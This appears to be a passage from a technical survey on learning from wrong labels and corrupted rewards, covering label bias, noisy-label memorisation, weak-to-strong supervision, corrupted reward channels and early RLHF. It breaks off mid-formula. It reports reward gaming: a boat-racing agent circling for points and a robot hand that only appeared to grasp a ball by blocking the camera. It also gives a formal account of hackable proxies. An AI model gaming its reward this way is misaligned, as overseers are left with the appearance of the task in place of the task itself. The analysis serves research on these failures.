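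Under demographic parity with one disadvantaged group, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. Suppose it halves them. A group member with a true probability of 1/2 then has a recorded probability of 1/3. If positive examples from the group get a weight of 2/3 and negative ones a weight of 1/3, both contribute 2/9 to training, and the learner recovers the probability of 1/2 without any labels being changed.

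The designers don't know the factor, so the algorithm searches for it. It trains a classifier, measures how far the group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and trains again.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Accuracy on correct labels was 88.18% without weights, 96.16% with them, and 97.85% after training on the original labels. For this test, they gave the method the correct proportion of twos, 10%. Nobody could provide an equivalent fact with certainty for their other datasets, such as one on income. On the income data, the weights almost eliminated the difference in positive predictions between groups, but raised the error on the recorded labels from 14.15% to 16.51%. If those labels are biased, the increase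 could mean that the classifier's predictions moved closer to the true labels or further from them.

The data can't confirm the fairness condition, just as they can't identify the label noise described earlier. If 30% of one group and 50% of another have positive labels, those records could come from equal groups with biased labels or from differing groups with accurate labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) object in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that reweighting relies on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels, which may not hold in practice.

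Imposing the wrong fairness condition can make the bias worse. In the health-cost study, Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 14.1% of the group that the cost predictor ranked highest. Demographic parity would have reduced their share to 12%, while predicting health directly raised it to 26.7%. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a related result for data in which some of one group's positives are labeled negative. Under certain conditions, requiring equal true-positive rates or suitably reweighting the data recovers the best classifier, but requiring demographic parity does not.

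### Limiting what the model can learn about the group

A learner can reproduce a bias against a group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias did less harm in datasets whose other features only weakly predicted group membership. In two of these datasets, even the maximum label bias did not significantly change the fairness measure.

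Isley and colleagues studied the opposite case, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. The inputs were mainly text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from documents such as essays and reference letters. Gender was not an input, but another model could infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order) of 99.6%.

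To measure the bias, they rewrote names, pronouns and other cues to make a male and a female version of each application. The male version scored higher by about 2b · 0.912 − 0.67 points, where 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the apparent gender. At b = 2.5 the gap is 3.9 points. If the programme had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, almost no women would have got in.

The −0.67 is a bias against men that appeared even with unaltered scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender instead. Finding a gap between groups in an audit therefore doesn't prove that the labels caused it. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm that penalised résumés containing the word "women's". The penalty is usually attributed to biased hiring records, but missing information could have had the same effect.

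Coston proposes a test that designers can run without observing the target. It checks whether a model predicts an acceptable proxy, such as later grades, significantly better than something it should not predict, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failed test is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. Passing doesn't rule out label bias, since a model can predict past admissions better than it predicts gender and still score women too low.

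As a remedy, Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a language model's scores for each application on hundreds of items from an expert rubric, such as coursework, grades and work experience. They report that this reduced the disparities between groups and improved the quality of the admitted students. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could check the results against the original scores. The bias they added depended only on gender. If real evaluators instead undervalue something that the rubric includes, such as a type of work experience more common among women, a model trained on their scores can still learn to undervalue it.

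## Neural networks trained on wrong labels (from 2017)

A large neural network has enough parameters to store every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Two studies published six months apart seemed to disagree about how much harm this does.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random class. They did not adjust any training settings. One classifier, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted its training data perfectly, but scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger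 network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added randomly labelled examples. On the MNIST digits, a network classified 91% of test images correctly after training on 100 random labels for every correct one. Another reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, a network's five best guesses included the true class for 70% of images.

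### Why a network can store any set of labels

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with two layers and only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. One way to build such a network is as follows:

- Use d weights to turn each example into a single number, choosing them so that no two examples get the same number, and sort the results as z₁ < z₂ < … < z_n.
- Give each of n hidden units a threshold, with the first just below z₁, the second between z₁ and z₂, and so on. A unit outputs the amount by which z exceeds its threshold, or zero if z is lower.
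- Add up the units' outputs, each multiplied by its own weight.

The first example activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The n output weights can therefore be set one after another so that each example gets exactly its recorded label. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the network above.

The same network can fit random labels, so its capacity alone can't explain why it does well on new images after training on true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the experiment shows only that explanations based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data is harmless.

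### Why the right answer can survive

In the MNIST experiment, each digit has about 6,000 correctly labelled images and 600,000 random labels. The random labels are spread evenly across all ten digits, including the correct one, so each gets about 60,000. The correct label therefore appears about 66,000 times and each wrong label about 60,000 times. Chance typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 350, which is far too little to erase a lead of 6,000.

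The labels of a single image are much less reliable. Each image has about 11 right labels and 10 of each wrong one, but each count varies by about 3, so the right label is the most common for only about one image in six. A network that stored each image's labels separately would get most images wrong, but a network can get them right by learning what all images of a digit have in common.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. Below that limit, the right label is still the most common one. The limit is one half with two classes, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis, and 90% with ten. In the MNIST experiment, about 89%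 of the labels were wrong, just below the limit.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which some wrong labels were more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. But training with more noise required more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten noisy labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty, for a total of 510,000 examples. Larger batches also helped, because the gradients from random labels roughly cancel when averaged. The study covers only noise that no adversary has chosen, which matters when others cite it in defence of fallible human raters.

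### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

A network trained on fully random labels can only memorise individual examples. When a dataset contains both real patterns and random errors, it matters which the network learns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for one pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. With random inputs or labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that the easy examples in real data share simple patterns, which the network learns before it memorises exceptions.

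Stopping training early can therefore preserve much of what the network has learned from the correct labels. Song and colleagues show that combining four other common safeguards against memorisation still leaves a large loss of accuracy when 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, are randomly wrong.

Rolnick and colleagues repeated each image with conflicting labels, which no classifier can fit, so their design might have prevented memorisation. To check this, they trained on 2,500 correct MNIST labels and attached the noisy labels either to the same images or to new ones. The results were almost identical. But MNIST has only 57,500 other training images, so this check covers at most 23 noisy labels per correct one.

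### Errors that follow features of the input

An annotator who mistakes some shirts for coats probably does so with shirts that look like coats, so the wrong labels follow a pattern. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) imitated such errors by using a trained network to find images that resembled another class and switching their labels to that class. It corrupted the training and validation sets in the same way but left the test set unchanged. The results below are for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes.

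| Share of labels wrong | Random errors: validation accuracy | Random errors: test accuracy | Feature-dependent errors: validation accuracy | Feature-dependent errors: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| 45% | 48% | 88% | 80% | 67% |

Random label errors lower the validation score because the classifier can't predict the wrong labels, but they barely reduce its true accuracy. When the errors depend on the features, the classifier learns to predict the wrong labels, so the validation score stays high while true accuracy falls. At 25% noise, a designer who had only the validation scores would prefer the classifier trained with feature-dependent errors, which has 80% test accuracy, to the one trained with random errors, which has 90%.

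More training data helped only when the label errors were random. At 35% noise, going from a tenth of the data to all of it raised test accuracy from 82% to 89% with random errors, but left it at 76–77% with feature-dependent ones. Theory predicts this error floor for a learner that cannot separate the errors from the task.

Early stopping also helps less when label errors depend on the input's features than when they are random. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) found that networks fitted feature-dependent errors more easily and reached a lower peak in test accuracy. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early in training. This is probably because the errors follow patterns shared across examples, which the network learns along with the correct ones. The paper also points out that discarding every wrongly labelled example would not fully solve the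 problem, because if annotators mislabel mainly the difficult images, too few of those would remain in the data.

### Testing for such errors in a real dataset

Chen and colleagues used Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images in 14 classes, to test whether real labeling errors depend only on the class. About 61.5% of the dataset's labels are correct, according to *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020).

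If labelling errors depended only on an image's true class, the best possible prediction of its recorded label would be the label that annotators most often give to that class. Chen and colleagues calculated from a relabelled sample that this prediction would be wrong for 38.2% of images. But when they trained a network on half of the dataset, it wrongly predicted only 16.1% of the recorded labels in the other half.

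Under the class-conditional assumption, the probability of beating the limit by ε on m images is at most e^(−2mε²). With ε = 0.2212 and m ≈ 500,000, this is below 10^(−21,250). This bound accounts only for chance in the validation half, not for error in the 38.2% estimate. That estimate comes from about 14,000 relabelled images, so its sampling error should be below one percentage point, much less than the 22-point gap. Photographs of the same product in both halves could explain part of the gap, because they may share a wrong label.

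The network agreed with 83.9% of the recorded labels, although only about 61.5% of them are right. So for at least 22% of the images, it must have predicted the dataset's wrong label without having trained on that image. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) also infers that the errors depend on the image, because a method built for such errors did better on Clothing1M than other methods did. This is weaker evidence, since the method could have done better for other reasons.

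### Simulated raters

Researchers can't vary the amount or type of label error in a real dataset. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a pool of networks on part of a dataset and used them to label the rest. They then trained a new network on these labels and compared it with one trained on labels with the same share of random errors.

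| Task | Number of classes | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with simulated raters | Accuracy with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node scans | 2 | 23% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 25% | 58.8% | 42.3% |

Feature-dependent errors aren't always worse than random ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that with two classes, simulated raters mislabel the ambiguous images that would help a learner locate the boundary. With 100 classes, the raters mostly confuse similar classes, such as two mammals, and leave the boundaries between mammals and vehicles intact, whereas random errors blur every boundary. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, and with 48% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, random errors became slightly less harmful than the raters' errors.

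The effect of methods for reducing memorisation also depended on the type of label error. On CIFAR-100, the best of them raised accuracy from 42.3% to 59.6% with random errors, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% with errors from simulated raters. A method tested only on random errors can therefore look much more useful than it would be in practice.

The simulation only roughly imitates people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the simulated labels and human labels of CIFAR-10 images was 0.18 at the lowest noise level, compared with 0.21 for random errors. The simulated raters are neural networks, so another network may learn their mistakes more easily than human ones.

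### Degraded images and the failure of a common remedy

Co-Teaching, a widely used remedy for label noise, relies on the fact that networks tend to learn correct labels first. It trains two networks together, and each trains on the examples where the other has the smallest loss. In the 2020 comparison of noise types, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 38% to 55% when 35% of the labels had feature-dependent errors.

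Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found conditions in which it does more harm than good. They degraded CIFAR-10 images, for example by lowering the contrast, and had four different networks label them. They then trained new networks on the original images with these labels. The first row of the table uses Gu and colleagues' simulated raters for comparison.

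| Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with plain training | Accuracy with Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% |

Many of the wrong labels fell into a single class. With pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images showed frogs. A network trained on such data can learn to predict "frog" for many kinds of image, which gives the wrong labels a small loss. Co-Teaching therefore keeps them and may discard correct labels instead.

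Islam and colleagues also suggest that a wrong label can plausibly describe the degraded image, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because with pixel noise Co-Teaching did about equally badly on the undamaged images (44.9%) and the degraded ones (44.7%). A second remedy, DivideMix, failed too, but it had already scored 15 points below plain training with simulated raters who were wrong only 11% of the time, so its failure is weaker evidence about the type of error. With around 10% or 20% of labels wrong, Co-Teaching still beat plain training whether the errors came from simulated raters or degraded images.

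### Label errors in standard test sets

All of these comparisons need a test set with correct labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets, including those of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used confident learning, which looks for examples whose recorded label conflicts with a confident prediction. It works in three steps:

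- Train a classifier on part of the data and record its predicted probabilities for the rest. Repeat with different parts until every example has a prediction from a model that has not seen its label.
- For each class, take all the examples that carry its label and average the probabilities that the model gives to that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
- Flag an example if its most probable class, among those whose probability reaches their threshold, differs from its recorded label.

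The first step matters because a network trained on a wrong label might have memorised it. The second step allows for classes the model is generally unsure about. If images labelled "cat" receive an average cat probability of 0.7, an image labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.75 is probably a cat.

The method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Crowdworkers reviewed the flagged images and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. These figures are lower bounds, because the method misses wrong labels that the model also predicts. The network trained on Clothing1M, for instance, would have predicted many of that dataset's wrong labels.

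Correcting the labels hardly changed how models ranked on the full ImageNet set, but greatly changed how they ranked on the mislabelled images. ResNet-18, a small network, came last of 34 models on these images when scored against the original labels and first against the corrected ones. On the corrected test set, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by about six percentage points. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce the systematic part of the label errors more closely, which inflates their scores when the test labels contain the same errors.

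### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the labels come from a less capable model than the one in training. Their concern was that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

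(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

On a set of language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but over 40% with stronger ones. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

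The students copied some of the weak model's mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. Their rate of agreement with the weak model was often higher than its accuracy. On the preference task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisor peaked and then declined within a single pass through the data. They had not seen any example twice, so they were probably learning a pattern in the weak model's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

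Burns and colleagues reduced the student's copying of the weak model's errors on the language tasks by adding a loss term that favours the student's own confident predictions. This recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap when the two models differed most in size. The method resembles pseudo-labelling and carries the same risk of reinforcing confident mistakes. None of their methods worked consistently in all three settings. They caution that their student may have had an unfair advantage because its pretraining text included human writing related to the tasks, and that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their student imitated the weak model's.

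*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student can correct wrong labels if the mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student tends to treat neighbours alike. Such a student cannot fit the wrong labels without getting many of those neighbours wrong.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a bound for numerical labels. Let t be the target, w the weak model's labels, and s the function closest to w among those that the student can learn. Suppose that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the set, and that t is one of them. Moving from s towards t then cannot bring the student closer to w, so the angle at s between w and t is at least 90 degrees. By the geometry of such triangles,

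‖s − t‖² ≤ ‖w − t‖² − ‖s − w‖²

If the weak labels have a mean squared error of 0.10 and the student's mean squared difference from them is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The guaranteed improvement equals the student's mean squared difference from the labels. A student that can reproduce the weak labels exactly will do so and will not improve on them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that student models gained more when their mistakes tended to differ from their supervisors'. They also found that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

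## Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning (from 2017)

A reinforcement learning agent influences which situations it meets. If the reward is too high in one situation out of a thousand, the agent can learn to go there and stay. A classifier doesn't choose its training examples, so even if it learns a rare wrong label perfectly, the error doesn't spread: with one mislabeled photograph in a thousand, it is wrong about only that photograph.

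OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that did this in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which increases when the boat hits targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for hitting targets made circling the optimal policy, so more training would not have corrected the behavior.

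### A true reward and an observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a general model of such failures. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s that determines what the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In most states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. One example from Everitt and colleagues is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The robot gets the same false reading each time it goes back to the shower. They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment.

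Without assumptions about the corruption, every agent can fail badly. For any world, there is a mirror-image world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption functions change to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose the robot can either shower or bake cakes. In one world, showering is truly worth 1 and baking 0, and in the mirror image these values are reversed. The robot cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share p of its time showering, it loses 1 − p per step in one world and p in the other, so it loses at least one half per step in at least one of them. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

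With more options, the loss can exceed this bound. A robot with ten activities must spend a tenth of its time or less on at least one of them. In some world with identical observations, that activity is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the robot loses at least 0.9 per step.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. In an environment with ten states, the observed rewards might be 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the agent might be able to move to any state and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. If that state and the one with an observed reward of 0.1 are both corrupt, their true rewards may be swapped, and the agent then receives 0.1 per step instead of 1. In the same setup with n states, two corrupt states are enough to cause a loss of 1 − 1/n per step.

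A more careful agent could treat the observed rewards as evidence and maximise the expected true reward, given its prior beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has the same worst case. Whichever state it prefers after exploring, there is a possible world that would produce the same observations and in which that state is the worst one. The agent will still do well on average if its prior beliefs are accurate, but it cannot use the observations to correct wrong beliefs.

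### Choosing at random among good options

Corrupt states do so much damage because the agent seeks the highest observed reward, and a corrupt state is likely to have it. A quantilising agent, which Taylor proposed in 2016, instead chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold.

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that the share of states with a true reward below any level δ is at most δ. At least 32 states then have a true reward of 0.968 or more, and the agent has only about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its expected loss is at most about 0.06 per step, whereas an agent that always chose the highest observed reward could lose almost all the available reward. In general, if a share c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c and the loss is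 at most 1 − (1 − √c)². This bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The quantilising agent used a threshold of 0.8. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs.

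| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Quantilising: observed | Quantilising: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, the two agents had the same observed reward but very different true rewards. With one goal tile, random choice barely helped. The average true reward was below the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have given, so the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in most runs.

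The random choice has to be among different sources of reward. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that occasionally takes a random action will still spend most of its time there. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies also fails if most of them reach the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that chooses among policies with different sources of reward, but it has to evaluate every possible policy, so they offer it only as a theoretical construction. They speculate that quantilising would work in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than ordinary play and a slightly lower threshold would include many winning runs.

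### Feedback about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts the false reading in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state while in another. For instance, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is.

In this version of the model, a corrupt state falsifies the information the agent receives there, whichever state the information is about. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and in both of them the agent learns that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. This must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent that observed 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 could not rule out that both states are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

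When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q observations, most are correct, so a majority vote finds the true reward. In either case, the agent's average loss per step falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations can meet this condition if the agent receives some of them in a controlled place such as a laboratory. Watching a person act may not meet it, because the person's actions mainly provide information about states close to the current one.

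The guarantee holds only if the error comes from the place where the agent receives the information. A supervisor who wrongly believes that long showers are good will give the same answer in every room, so a majority vote will not correct the error. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such misjudgements requires different assumptions. Reward models learned from human preferences are also exposed to these misjudgements. The corruption in the model is also assumed to be fixed, so the model does not cover an agent that tampers with its own sensors over time.

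### Rewards flipped at fixed rates

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, obtained a much more hopeful result for a narrower kind of error. Suppose there are two reward levels, r₊ and r₋. The agent observes r₋ in place of a true r₊ with probability e₊, and r₊ in place of a true r₋ with probability e₋. If these rates are the same in every state, the agent can replace each observed reward with a substitute:

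- for an observed r₊, [(1 − e₋) · r₊ − e₊ · r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋);
- for an observed r₋, [(1 − e₊) · r₋ − e₋ · r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

This method applies the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues to rewards. The substitute reward equals the true reward on average, and Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these substitute rewards converges to the optimal policy when the error rates are known.

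One of their tests used CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Every step earns a reward of 1, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. They changed a share of the rewards to −1. The table gives the average score of dueling DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Share of rewards flipped | No correction | Correction with known rates | Correction with estimated rates |
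|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| 70% | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

The uncorrected agent fails when 70% of rewards read −1 instead of 1, because the average reward per step is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and it learns to drop the pole as soon as possible. With the correction, a reading of 1 counts as 5.67 and a reading of −1 stays at −1, so the average is 0.3 · 5.67 − 0.7 ≈ 1.

In tasks of fixed length, flips between two reward levels are less harmful because, like randomly flipped labels, they shrink the differences between options but keep their order, provided that e₊ + e₋ is below 1. With three or more levels, flips at fixed rates can change the best policy. Suppose one action always earns 2 but the agent observes 0 in 60% of cases, while another always earns 1 and the agent always observes it correctly. The first action's observed reward then averages 0.8, so it appears worse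 than the second.

To correct errors among several reward levels, Wang and colleagues put the error rates in a confusion matrix C, the counterpart of the transition matrix for labels. They then multiply the list of reward levels by the inverse of C. In this example, an observed 2 counts as 5, and the better action averages 0.4 · 5 = 2 again. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

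As with labels, the correction replaces bias with extra noise. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, which Gupta and Joshi equate with the Youden index of an automatic checker. When det(C) is 0.3, the bound is about 11 times higher than without errors.

If the designers don't know the rates, the agent can estimate them by visiting the same state and action repeatedly and treating the most common reading as the true reward. This works only if the true reward is the same on every visit. Otherwise, an action that truly earns 1 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest looks the same as one that always earns 1 but has 70% of its rewards flipped. The most common reading must also be correct. In CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped, the most common reading is the wrong one, −1, so it is unclear how the estimated rates led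 to a score of 191.3. The result with known rates is better evidence at that noise level.

### The assumption that separates the two results

Wang and colleagues explain that their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because their errors are random. The probability of an error must also depend only on the true reward, not on the state. If the sensor gave a false reading on 90% of visits to the shower and never anywhere else, the errors would be random, but the agent would still learn to prefer the shower.

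The correction therefore fails for the robot in the shower. Suppose the sensor reads 1 there instead of 0, and these false readings make up 1% of all the readings that should be 0. With e₋ = 0.01 and e₊ = 0, a reading of 1 still counts as 1 and a reading of 0 counts as −0.01, so the shower still gets the highest possible reward. An agent that estimated the error rates by majority vote would find no errors, because the sensor gives the same reading on every visit to the shower.

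Equal error rates in every state are still not quite enough, because flipping 30% of rewards in both directions gives the same readings as reversing every true reward and flipping 70%. The designers must also know the rates, or at least know that the most common reading is the true one. The confusion matrix must be invertible too, which for two reward levels means that e₊ + e₋ is not 1.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves a related limit for proxy rewards in general. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can increase the expected proxy reward while reducing the expected true reward. If the agent can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant or, trivially, when both rank all policies in the same order. Flipping two-level rewards at fixed rates preserves that order in tasks of fixed length, but a false reward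 in a single state generally does not. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies.

### Separating people's goals from their errors

Designers can avoid writing a reward function by inferring one from people's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. But people make mistakes, so their behaviour is also an imperfect signal of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish people's goals from their errors.

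A person can be modelled as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Someone who always chooses cake over fruit may prefer cake, or may prefer fruit but choose badly. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. More observations don't help identify the reward, since this argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

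A preference for simple explanations often resolves this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much simpler than π itself. But three uninformative pairs are almost as simple as that:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
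- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic description of a person, they argue, needs more information than π contains, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate or wine. Simplicity would then favour the uninformative pairs. They support the claim about extra information with examples, not a proof, and it could be wrong. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour itself works by planning towards their goals, the realistic pair is about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity could not separate that pair from its opposite, because converting one into the other takes only two minus signs.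 In the opposite pair, the person wants the reverse of R and plans to get as little of it as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope for the inference. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Designers could build some of these into a learning system, although the choice of assumptions matters. A common one is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In its standard form, the odds of choosing A over B are e^d, where d is A's value minus B's. If habit makes someone choose the worse of two options 80% of the time, a system using this assumption infers that this option is better by ln 4, or about 1.39. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it more promising to start from this assumption and let the planner adapt to a person's systematic errors.

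Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also narrow the choice. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, but an observer could tell the two explanations apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. This requires knowing what the quantities in her reasoning represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a short program with labelled variables. The observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but would then have to assume that she isn't making a mistake.

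## Reward models learned from human preferences (from 2017)

When designers cannot write down a reward, they can ask people to compare outputs and train a network to predict which ones people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its modern form in a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and became the usual way to turn language models into assistants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early failure, in which people were training a robotic hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned only to appear to grasp it, by placing itself between the ball and the camera.

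### From comparisons to a score

For a language model, RLHF usually has three steps:

- The model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and raters record which one they prefer.
- A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices.
- Further training adjusts the language model so that its responses get high scores.

The second step uses the standard model of people's random mistakes from the previous section, in a form that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

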